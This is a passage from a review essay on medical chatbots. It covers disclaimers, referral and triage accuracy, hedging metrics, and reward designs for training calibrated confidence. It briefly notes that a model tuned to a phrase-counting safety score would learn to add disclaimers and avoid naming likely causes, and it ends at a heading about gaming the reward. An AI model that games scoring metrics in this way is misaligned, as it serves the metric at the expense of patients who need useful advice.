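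Models that rarely give disclaimers may still send nearly everyone to a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, took 227 real queries from online medical services, all from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone in person. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 queries as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 answered them all in July 2025, which gave 908 answers. GPT-4o then placed each answer in one of five categories:

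1. no disclaimer or referral
2. a general disclaimer
3. advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist, get worse or change
4. advice to see a doctor
5. advice to see a doctor urgently.

Reis and colleagues assigned each answer the highest category that applied to any part of it, and 97% of answers were in category 3 or above. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the test by Sharma and colleagues, yet 89% of its answers in the test by Reis and colleagues were in category 4 or 5. The two results are compatible because Sharma and colleagues didn't count referrals as disclaimers, and Reis and colleagues recorded only the referral when an answer contained both a referral and a disclaimer.

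Like a disclaimer, "see a doctor" tells the man with chest pain little if the chatbot says it to nearly everyone. He learns more from being told how soon to go. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent queries, and only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency queries fell below category 4.

GPT-4o was less good at conveying urgency. It gave 23 urgent referrals, two of them for low-urgency queries, so at least 19 of the 40 people with high-urgency queries didn't get one. Some of them may not have needed one, since the high-urgency group included people who needed timely rather than immediate care. GPT-4o's agreement with doctors on the categories was also only moderate for some models' answers. Reis and colleagues didn't check whether the medical advice was right or where in the answer the referral came. Grok 3's answers averaged 785 words, so a reader could easily miss a referral.

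### What the decline shows

Sharma and colleagues say they can't determine why disclaimers declined, because companies don't disclose how they build such features. One possible reason is commercial, since repeated disclaimers probably make a chatbot less pleasant to use. Companies may also have decided that better models needed fewer warnings. Among the models that interpreted images, the more accurate ones did tend to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models are generally more accurate, so anything else that changed over those years could produce the same correlation.

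Raters' preferences would also explain the decline. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise "I'm not entirely sure". They may well penalise "I am not a doctor" too, but this needs its own test, because a rater might tire of the same warning and still want to know about a doubt specific to the case. The large differences between models of the same year also suggest that each company's decisions matter, including what it tells its raters. Researchers could test the role of raters' preferences by scoring the same answers with and without a disclaimer on several reward models, and by counting disclaimers before and after preference training of a single model.

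None of this would show whether the models became more overconfident. Suppose a model states every diagnosis as certain, is right 70% of the time, and ends each answer with a disclaimer. If its developer removes the disclaimer, the model's stated certainty and accuracy stay the same, so it is no more overconfident than before. Sharma and colleagues recommend that future studies compare disclaimers with confidence scores and hedging.

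In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller and colleagues (2026) examined both the tone and the quality of chatbot answers. In February 2025 they put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek). Two experts in each field rated the answers and considered 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The chatbots sounded confident throughout and refused only two of the 250 requests. If good and bad answers sound equally confident, readers can't use tone to tell them apart.

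The failure rate doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use, because Tiller and colleagues chose topics prone to misinformation and worded their questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and companies have since replaced these models. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

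The experts also looked for false balance, presenting scientific and unscientific claims as if they had similar support. More hedging can make an answer worse by creating this false balance. For example, a chatbot that writes "experts disagree about whether vaccines cause autism" expresses doubt that the evidence doesn't support.

### Hedging as part of a safety score

One study of children's health questions seems to show that hedging makes answers safer. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, Zolfaghari (2026) sent two Llama models and Mistral-7B 300 questions from worried parents, half real and half written by a language model. Software scored each answer's safety from 0 to 15 by searching for certain phrases. The number of hedging phrases had a correlation of 0.68 with this score, and Zolfaghari concludes that hedging is a robust safety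 mechanism.

Much of that correlation comes from how the score works:

- up to 5 points for a referral
- up to 3 points for not giving a definite diagnosis
- up to 3 points for hedging, one per phrase
- up to 2 points for recognising an emergency
- up to 2 points for not giving doses or treatment instructions.

The score includes points for hedging phrases, so an answer with more of them automatically scores higher. Answers with at least two such phrases averaged 12.1 points and the rest averaged 9.8, but about 2 points of that 2.3-point difference come directly from the points for hedging.

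Zolfaghari also reports that every answer with two or more hedging phrases included a referral and none gave a definite diagnosis. Among the other answers, 94% included a referral and 9% gave a definite diagnosis. But the published averages imply that fewer than ten of the 876 successful answers had that many hedging phrases, so these differences could easily be chance. The comparison between models shows the opposite pattern, with Mistral-7B hedging most often (in 22% of its answers) and also giving inappropriate diagnoses most often (13%, compared with 6% and 8% for the Llama models).

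Also, most of the phrases on the list aren't hedges in the sense used so far. Zolfaghari's examples, "I am not a doctor", "cannot diagnose" and "should consult", are disclaimers or referrals. The models were instructed to use wording such as "could be" and "possibly", but their answers contained an average of at most 0.22 counted phrases each, so the software probably didn't count such words. It did treat "sounds like" followed by a disease as a definite diagnosis, although most readers would take it as tentative. A model tuned for this score would learn to add disclaimers and avoid naming the most likely cause.

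The table shows how the three answers about chest pain would probably do under each of these methods.

| Answer | Disclaimer (Sharma and colleagues) | Category from 1 to 5 (Reis and colleagues) | Hedging points from 0 to 3 (Zolfaghari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | No | 1 | 0 |
| Flat with a disclaimer | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Informative | No | 3 or 5 | 0 |

The flat answer with a disclaimer would score higher than the informative one under two of the three methods. The informative answer would score higher only on the scale that includes referrals, where its category would depend on whether the judge counted "call an ambulance if" as urgent or conditional. Under none of the methods would an answer score higher for naming the alternatives or asking about the stairs. To score these, an audit would need clinicians to list, for each question, what is uncertain and which missing fact matters most.

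### General warnings and readers' judgment

Evidence on how disclaimers affect readers is mixed. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers barely changed how people saw AI-generated text, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, seven of the 15 chatbot replies carried a disclaimer, and its effect on people's willingness to seek a second opinion varied by reply. As with tone, the survey can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the advice.

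More detailed warnings have a clearer effect on trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a preregistered experiment published in November 2026, divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" below the chatbot's answers. The other four first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an account of how the models' design leads to them. Everyone then went through the same five conversations, on topics such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

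| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Standard line only (116 people) | Risk cards (384 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards, especially those about health, lowered trust significantly. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect. People's confidence about when to use a chatbot fell slightly, possibly by chance, although the researchers had predicted it would rise.

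That isn't necessarily a failure. In the group that saw only the standard line, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were surest about when to use them. The cards brought less knowledgeable people closer to the others on both measures, and some of them may have been right to become less sure. People who knew more became more confident after reading the cards. But the experiment measured knowledge with only two questions and didn't ask anyone to decide whether a particular answer was right, so it can't show whether anyone's judgment improved. It also can't show whether the standard line itself has any effect, because every group saw some kind of warning.

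The participants' comments suggest why lower trust didn't make decisions easier. Many wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely mentioned what they would verify or how. The cards described risks of language models in general, so they didn't indicate which answers to doubt. The cards also made participants less inclined to prefer the chatbot to a web search for medical questions, but not for companionship.

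Such cards might be a useful introduction for the man with chest pain, but he would still need to know whether this answer was doubtful. The question about the stairs gives him something specific he can check without knowing anything about AI.

### Hedges that doctors rank in the same order

The informative answer also depends on the man understanding "most likely" and "less likely but possible" roughly as the developer intended. Liu and Cohan found that models' hedges convey little beyond whether a hedge is present. Radiologists' reports are evidence that people can convey more with their hedges, at least within a profession.

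Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, studied 1,473 chest X-ray reports. About 15% of the findings in them were tentative. The researchers picked out the 42 most common hedging phrases, such as "likely", "may", "suggesting" and "cannot be excluded", and ranked them as follows:

1. They took two sentences from real reports, each with a different hedging phrase, and hid the name of the finding.
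2. A language model chose the sentence that expressed more certainty that the finding was present.
3. They repeated this ten times for every pair of phrases with each of four models, which gave 34,440 comparisons.
4. A rating system designed for competitive games turned the results into a score for each phrase, treating every comparison as a match. The scores ran from 7 for "less likely" to 43 for "most likely".

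Two radiologists, two general practitioners, an internist and an oncologist then judged 50 of the pairs. Each doctor's choices matched the ranking on 66% to 86% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The doctors agreed substantially with one another (kappa 0.72). Doctors who write such reports and doctors who read them therefore seem to rank certainty in roughly the same order, although one of the general practitioners matched the ranking least often.

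Agreement on the order doesn't mean agreement on the numbers. Rabaey and colleagues chose this method because earlier attempts to have radiologists assign a probability to each phrase had produced widely varying answers. To get probabilities from their ranking, they had to choose values for the top and bottom phrases and fit a curve between them:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\mu - \mu_0)}}$$

Here μ is the phrase's score, and the two chosen values determine α and μ₀. The choice strongly affects phrases near the bottom. If "less likely" is set to 5% and "most likely" to 95%, a phrase with a score of 15 corresponds to 16%. If they are set to 20% and 90%, the same phrase corresponds to 35%.

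Even without exact probabilities, developers could use such a ranking to check whether a model's "likely" diagnoses are right more often than its "possible" ones. They would also need to consider the wording around each phrase, since Rabaey and colleagues note that "probably pneumonia given patient history" conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia".

The six judges were all doctors, and patients may rank the phrases differently. Patients also have less use for fine distinctions between hedges. The man with chest pain needs to know that pain spreading to his jaw means he should call an ambulance, not whether "may represent" is stronger than "cannot be excluded".

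## Tests of when chatbots send people to care

The man with chest pain has to decide whether to stay at home. That depends less on the most likely diagnosis than on how likely the dangerous ones are. Suppose that missing an emergency does harm $M$, an unnecessary trip to hospital does harm $V$, and the chance of an emergency is $p$. Sending him does less harm on average if $pM > (1-p)V$, which gives

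$$p > \frac{V}{V+M}$$

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip, a chatbot should send someone to emergency care when the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A model that estimates a 95% chance of a strained muscle and a 5% chance of a heart attack should therefore tell the person to go. If it writes only "You have strained a chest muscle", it leaves out the 5% chance that should have determined its advice, which is among the most harmful omissions a health answer can make.

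Sending people to care needlessly also does harm. Suppose 5 in 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about a symptom need emergency care. A chatbot that sends all five, but also 10% of the others, causes about 100 unnecessary trips. Those people lose time and money, and they lengthen the queue for the five. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI has said that about 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. At that scale, even a small rate of needless referrals could burden clinics.

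### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it judged how urgently patients needed care, starting two days after the launch. The researchers wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They collected 960 answers by running each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care such as poor insurance, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms.

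For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care, and three physicians set the correct level. For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted two adjacent levels. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct level.

| Right level of care | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
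| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. The paper's abstract is easy to misread because it gives the shares triaged correctly, 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies, immediately after mentioning failures.

The 52% error rate comes from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 answers. It therefore seems to miss emergencies that are still developing, and 52% isn't an estimate of how many emergencies it misses overall. A reviewer in the study's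 *Peer Review File* also pointed out that most of the 16 variations hardly affected the answers, so the test was effectively smaller than its 960 answers suggest.

Most of the over-triage was by one level, usually to a scheduled visit, and never to an emergency department. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of non-urgent cases when it had only symptoms and history, and 34% when it also had findings such as test results. For a patient with a sore throat, it always recommended staying at home when given a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, but usually recommended seeing a doctor when given no test result. The physicians' label was the same in both versions, so the scoring counted this caution as an error, although a missing test result is a good reason for doubt.

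Comments from friends and relatives, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", affected only the vignettes with two acceptable levels. The recommendation changed in 13.3% of answers with a comment and 3.3% of those without. The abstract attributes this to people playing symptoms down, but some of the comments were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

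For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

The prompt also asked for a confidence rating, which averaged 79.3% on correct answers and 76.1% on wrong ones, according to the *Peer Review File*. Among answers to the same vignette, the rating didn't predict which were right. As on exam questions, a reader couldn't have used the rating to decide which advice to question.

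### Three faults behind a triage error

An under-triaged emergency can result from a wrong judgment, a right judgment poorly stated, or a doubt that the model didn't act on.

Some of the answers about ketoacidosis look like wrong judgments, which clearer wording would not have corrected. ChatGPT Health recognised "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis but recommended an outpatient visit, though the condition is an emergency by definition.

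A model can identify the danger correctly but explain it so poorly that the reader comes away with a weaker warning. For example, a long answer might recommend care today, and the emergency department if a reading is high, but the patient might remember only "see a doctor".

The asthma answers are the best example of a chatbot expressing doubt but not acting on it. ChatGPT Health called the patient's raised carbon dioxide an early sign of poor breathing, then wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The findings didn't need to prove it, because at a threshold of 2%, a 10% chance of respiratory failure would have been enough to send the patient to emergency care.

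Researchers could separate these faults by also asking the model how likely an emergency is. If it gave a low probability to a real emergency, its judgment was wrong. If it gave 20% and still recommended waiting, its advice didn't reflect its uncertainty. To find judgments that are right but poorly stated, clinicians could read the whole answer and patients could say what they would do next. Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't collect this evidence, so their examples can be sorted this way only tentatively.

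### How the answer format changes the result

Medical Economics reports that an OpenAI spokesperson objected that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from one prompt. The test's prompt required the system to use only the information in the message and to pick a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such instructions matter. They tested six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 60 vignettes without the 16 variations. They used either the original wording or a version in a patient's words, and asked for a letter or free text. Two language models then assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

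| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but the under-triage rate tripled between the original prompt and free text in a patient's words. In that last format, every under-triaged answer was one level too low, at 24–48 hours. For ketoacidosis without blood tests, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, and the scale has no level for "today". When the same message asked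 the models to answer with a letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

Much of the 50% therefore seems to be sound advice that the scoring couldn't represent. But the models gave their letter and free-text answers in separate responses, so they may also have recommended somewhat less urgent care in free text. By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient could check or report, and 37% asked a question. These answers express informative uncertainty, which can't be credited on a four-letter scale.

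Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also cause errors. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in only 4 of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, but recommended it in all 25 free-text answers. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn that claim.

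Their clinician also disagreed that the original asthma vignettes required an emergency department. If the clinician is right, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors on emergencies were not errors. However, with the original prompt, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 answers to the asthma vignette that included test results, so the emergency label is at least defensible for that vignette.

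### Deferral and the clinician's disagreements

In the companion study *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (May 2026), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues looked for the source of the format effect inside three small open models. They gave the models the same 60 cases in a patient's words and compared letter answers with free-text answers. Free text raised accuracy by 17 points for Gemma 3 4B but lowered it by 10 for Gemma 3 12B and by 7 for Qwen3-8B, though the Qwen result could be chance. Gemma 3 4B didn't choose the emergency department for any of the four clear emergencies in either format, which suggests its judgment was wrong.

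The researchers trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether emergency care was among the acceptable answers. While the models processed the case, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.95. Just before the models gave their answer letter, it was 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen. The researchers conclude that the answer format mainly affects how a model selects its answer, not how it represents the case. This is plausible, but the AUROC fell about as much before free-text answers, so the drop alone can't explain the format's effect.

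They also had the two judges rescore the free-text answers with "deferred" as a fifth option. This option was for answers that committed to no level and made the choice depend on information they asked for, or that recommended a doctor without saying when. Both judges chose it for none of Gemma 3 4B's 60 answers, four of Gemma 3 12B's and two of Qwen's, so deferral explains little of the format effect in these models. These rates are far below the 60% of answers that were conditional in the other study, partly because an answer such as "be seen today, and go to hospital if it gets worse" is conditional but still commits to a level.

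One deferred answer told a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure to go to the emergency department if a reading was over 180/120, to a clinic that day or the next if the upper number was between 140 and 180, and to a doctor within two weeks if it was lower. When the judges had only four levels to choose from, both scored this answer as "see a doctor in the next few weeks".

A clinician then reviewed 16 answers without seeing the judges' scores. Agreement was high (kappa 0.81), and the clinician considered three of Gemma 3 12B's four deferrals appropriate. Two disagreements are more informative:

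- In one case, the model recommended monitoring at home, which matched the benchmark, and both judges agreed. The clinician thought the model should have deferred, because only time would show whether the symptoms would subside.
- In the asthma case without test results, the judges read the answer as recommending a doctor within 24–48 hours. The clinician saw it as a failure to commit and thought the patient needed a definite, urgent recommendation.

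A benchmark has to score deferral according to whether the patient can safely wait for the missing information. Always rewarding deferral would give the wrong score in the asthma case, as would always penalising it in the other case.

### Committing before the evidence is in

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, by giving them information about each patient in stages, as a triage nurse would receive it. The test used 425 simulated conversations between nurses and patients, which language models had generated from real hospital records. The six models first saw the opening four turns, which contained the main complaint, and then the rest in four steps. At each stage they could commit to one of five urgency levels or wait, but they had to choose by the end.

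The models had committed to a level in 68% to 89% of the conversations by halfway through the remaining turns. Three clinicians did the same task on 50 of the conversations and tended to commit later. Agreement with the correct levels was 0.89 to 0.94 for the clinicians and 0.01 to 0.30 for the models, measured by weighted kappa, which counts larger errors more heavily.

Early commitment measures overconfidence through a model's behaviour, without asking it for a number. Waiting carried no penalty in this test, so a model had little reason to commit unless the remaining turns were unlikely to change its answer. A model that commits early and is often wrong has acted with more confidence than its accuracy justifies. The measure also allows a direct comparison with clinicians and avoids the problem that models use confidence scales differently. But it should be read alongside accuracy, because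 committing early is efficient for someone who is usually right.

Waiting would have helped these models little, however. When they had to choose a level at every checkpoint, their agreement stayed roughly flat or fell. Claude's went from 0.39 after the opening to 0.35 at the end. Deleting later turns made almost no difference, while deleting the opening usually lowered agreement. When a separate prompt asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list danger signs in the later turns, they found more in the urgent cases, so they could extract the evidence but didn't use it to revise the level.

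Token probabilities also became less accurate as the conversation went on. For Qwen-3.5-27B, the average surprisal of the correct level (the negative logarithm of its probability) rose from 2.51 to 3.71 nats, a fall in typical probability from about 8% to 2%. A model that gave each of the five levels 20% would have scored 1.61, better than any of the four open models at any checkpoint. The token probabilities were themselves badly overconfident, so uncertainty seems to be largely missing from these models rather than suppressed in their answers.

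The gap between models and clinicians may be smaller with real patients. The clinicians had at most two years' experience in emergency medicine, so their near-perfect scores may mean the simulated conversations made the right level unusually obvious to a person. On 50 other conversations, which clinicians had written, the models' agreement at the end was better, at 0.48 to 0.63. Srirag and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main comparison, although switching it on didn't generally help.

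### Doubts lost between model and user

A chatbot also has to get good advice across to users in conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, then chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

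When the models received the full scenarios without a user, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time. People who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was better than these users at naming conditions and about as good at choosing care.

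Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only seven of those users added more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were relevant, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

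Listing several conditions expresses some doubt, but users can't learn from the list which ones are dangerous or how to tell them apart. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Two others described a brain haemorrhage to the model in very similar words, and one received advice to lie down in a dark room while the other received advice to seek emergency care. Sampling the model repeatedly might have shown this inconsistency, and therefore its doubt, but each user saw only one answer.

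The trial didn't vary how the models expressed uncertainty, so it can't show whether expressing doubt more clearly would have improved decisions. When tested alone, the models still chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time, so better communication couldn't have prevented every error. People in all groups tended to underestimate urgency, and using the models didn't significantly change this, so the trial provides no evidence that chatbots sent too many people to hospital.

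Tests with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results on each scenario didn't predict how well people did on the same scenario.

### Results for later models

The models in that trial date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three newer models on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 150 answers, 50 of them to high-risk questions.

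| Model | Under-triaged, high-risk questions | Under-triaged, all questions | Over-triaged, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22% | 13.3% | 7.3% |

ChatGPT-5.5 had the lowest rates of both under-triage and over-triage, so it didn't avoid under-triage by sending more people to care. Its under-triage rate of 8% is much lower than ChatGPT Health's 52%, but the questions were different and the 8% represents only four errors, so the difference doesn't measure improvement.

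OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, now performs about as well as the company's frontier reasoning models on its hardest health evaluations. That result covers health answers in general, not emergencies specifically. No independent group seems to have repeated the full 960-answer test on a later version of ChatGPT Health.

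Repeating the test in the same format would not show what happens when the system can ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model can ask for a missing fact and get the same answer. In the ketoacidosis case, the model could then ask for the glucose reading before the researchers scored its advice.

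## Training models to state calibrated confidence

For the man with chest pain, a stated 5% chance of a heart attack would be more useful than another hedge, but only if about 5% of such patients were having one. ChatGPT Health's ratings of its own confidence were far less informative than that, as were most models' ratings on exam questions. Steering a model's activations can correct such ratings, but it requires a probe each time someone uses the model. The alternative is to train the model to state better numbers by scoring its confidence along with its answer.

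### Rewards that favour honest confidence

Suppose a model gives a diagnosis and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues propose the reward

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual point for a right answer, and the second subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome, as in the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

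$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for stating 1.0 and 0.45 for stating 0.5. If the model only received one point for each right answer, all three would average 0.7, so training would not favour the calibrated number. The reward also favours the most likely diagnosis, because calibrated confidence gives an average of $p^2$. Switching to a diagnosis with a 30% chance of being right would give at most 0.09.

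The logarithmic reward is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. If the model is right with probability $p$, the average reward is $p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. This is also highest at $q = p$, so both rewards are based on proper scoring rules, but they differ in the size of the penalty for confident errors.

| Confidence stated in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
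|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 |

The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is only slightly larger at 99% confidence than at 90%, while the logarithmic penalty doubles. The logarithmic penalty seems better suited to medicine, where a 1 in 10 chance of a missed heart attack calls for different advice from a 1 in 100 chance. But it is infinite for a wrong answer at 100% confidence, so developers have to cap the model's confidence just below that.

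### Training the confidence without changing the answer

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B with the logarithmic reward on trivia questions. The model answered a question, software marked the answer, and the model then rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 10. Training adjusted only the rating. The table compares the result with other ways of getting a confidence score for the same model.

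| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 34.6 points | 0.59 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 11.3 points | 0.82 | 62.2% |
| Probe trained on activations | 1.9 points | 0.82 | 59.3% |
| Stated confidence after training | 2.3 points | 0.86 | 63.1% |

Before training, the model mostly rated its confidence 8 or higher. Afterwards it used much more of the scale, and its ratings separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the probe did. Two changes to preference training that Leng and colleagues proposed helped little in the same comparison, leaving calibration errors of 33 and 36 points.

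This is good evidence that the model's doubt about trivia was mostly suppressed rather than absent, since the training taught it no new answers. Some of the improvement may still come from new knowledge, because thousands of marked answers also teach a model which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

The trivia training partly carried over to medical exam questions. Calibration error fell from 45 points to 11, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66, so the ratings went from useless to modestly informative. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but calibration error stayed at about 29 points. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a version on questions with several right answers, having the model rate its confidence in each answer it listed. Calibration error fell from 53 points to 8. A doctor would learn much more from a list of possible diagnoses with a calibrated probability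 for each than from the lists of five, without probabilities, that misled Spitzer's radiologists.

### An agent that orders tests

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, applied the logarithmic reward to a system that investigates patients step by step. They used the hospital records of 2,400 people with appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. The system starts with the patient's history and then repeats two steps:

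1. A "hypothesis agent" names the likeliest diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 10.
2. A "decision agent" reads this and either orders another test or gives a final diagnosis.

Both agents are the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different prompts. Training alternated between three goals: naming the correct diagnosis, stating calibrated confidence, and reaching a correct final diagnosis without expensive tests.

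| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that were right | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Calibration error of the hypotheses | 6.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Final diagnoses right (average of the four diseases) | 64.5% | 81.3% |
| Average cost of tests per patient | $1,522 | $1,296 |

It isn't clear how much the better-calibrated confidence contributed to accuracy. Removing the hypothesis agent lowered final accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5% in versions trained without test costs, but doing so removed the working diagnosis as well as the confidence rating. Calibration was also fairly good from the start, perhaps because the prompt told the model that the patient had one of four diseases. In an emergency department, 90% confidence in appendicitis would be misleading if the patient had an ectopic pregnancy, which isn't one of the four.

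The records contain only the tests that doctors ordered. The system could therefore learn to skip unnecessary tests, but not to order useful ones that the doctors hadn't thought of.

### Training the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues used their Brier-based reward to train both the answers and the stated confidence of a model, Qwen2.5-7B. The questions required combining facts from two paragraphs, but the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of them, so the model often lacked information it needed. They compared this model with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, and tested all versions on six other sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

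| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Brier-based reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 points |

After ordinary training, accuracy and calibration error added up to 100 on both kinds of question, as they would for a model that always stated 100% confidence. No rater was involved, so this is another case of overconfidence without a human preference for confident answers. The Brier-based reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy.

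Besides being trained with the new reward, the model wrote an analysis of its doubts before stating a number. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 37 points to 34. Removing the analysis from the Brier-trained model raised its error to just 9 points, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement. Telling a chatbot to reflect on its uncertainty is much cheaper than retraining it, but apparently much less effective.

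On the other sets, an error of 21 points is still large. The model also gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. If a chatbot told one patient that his chest pain was 80% likely to be a strained muscle, and told another with the same symptoms that the pain was 60% likely to be a heart attack, at least one figure would be wrong.

### How a model can game the reward

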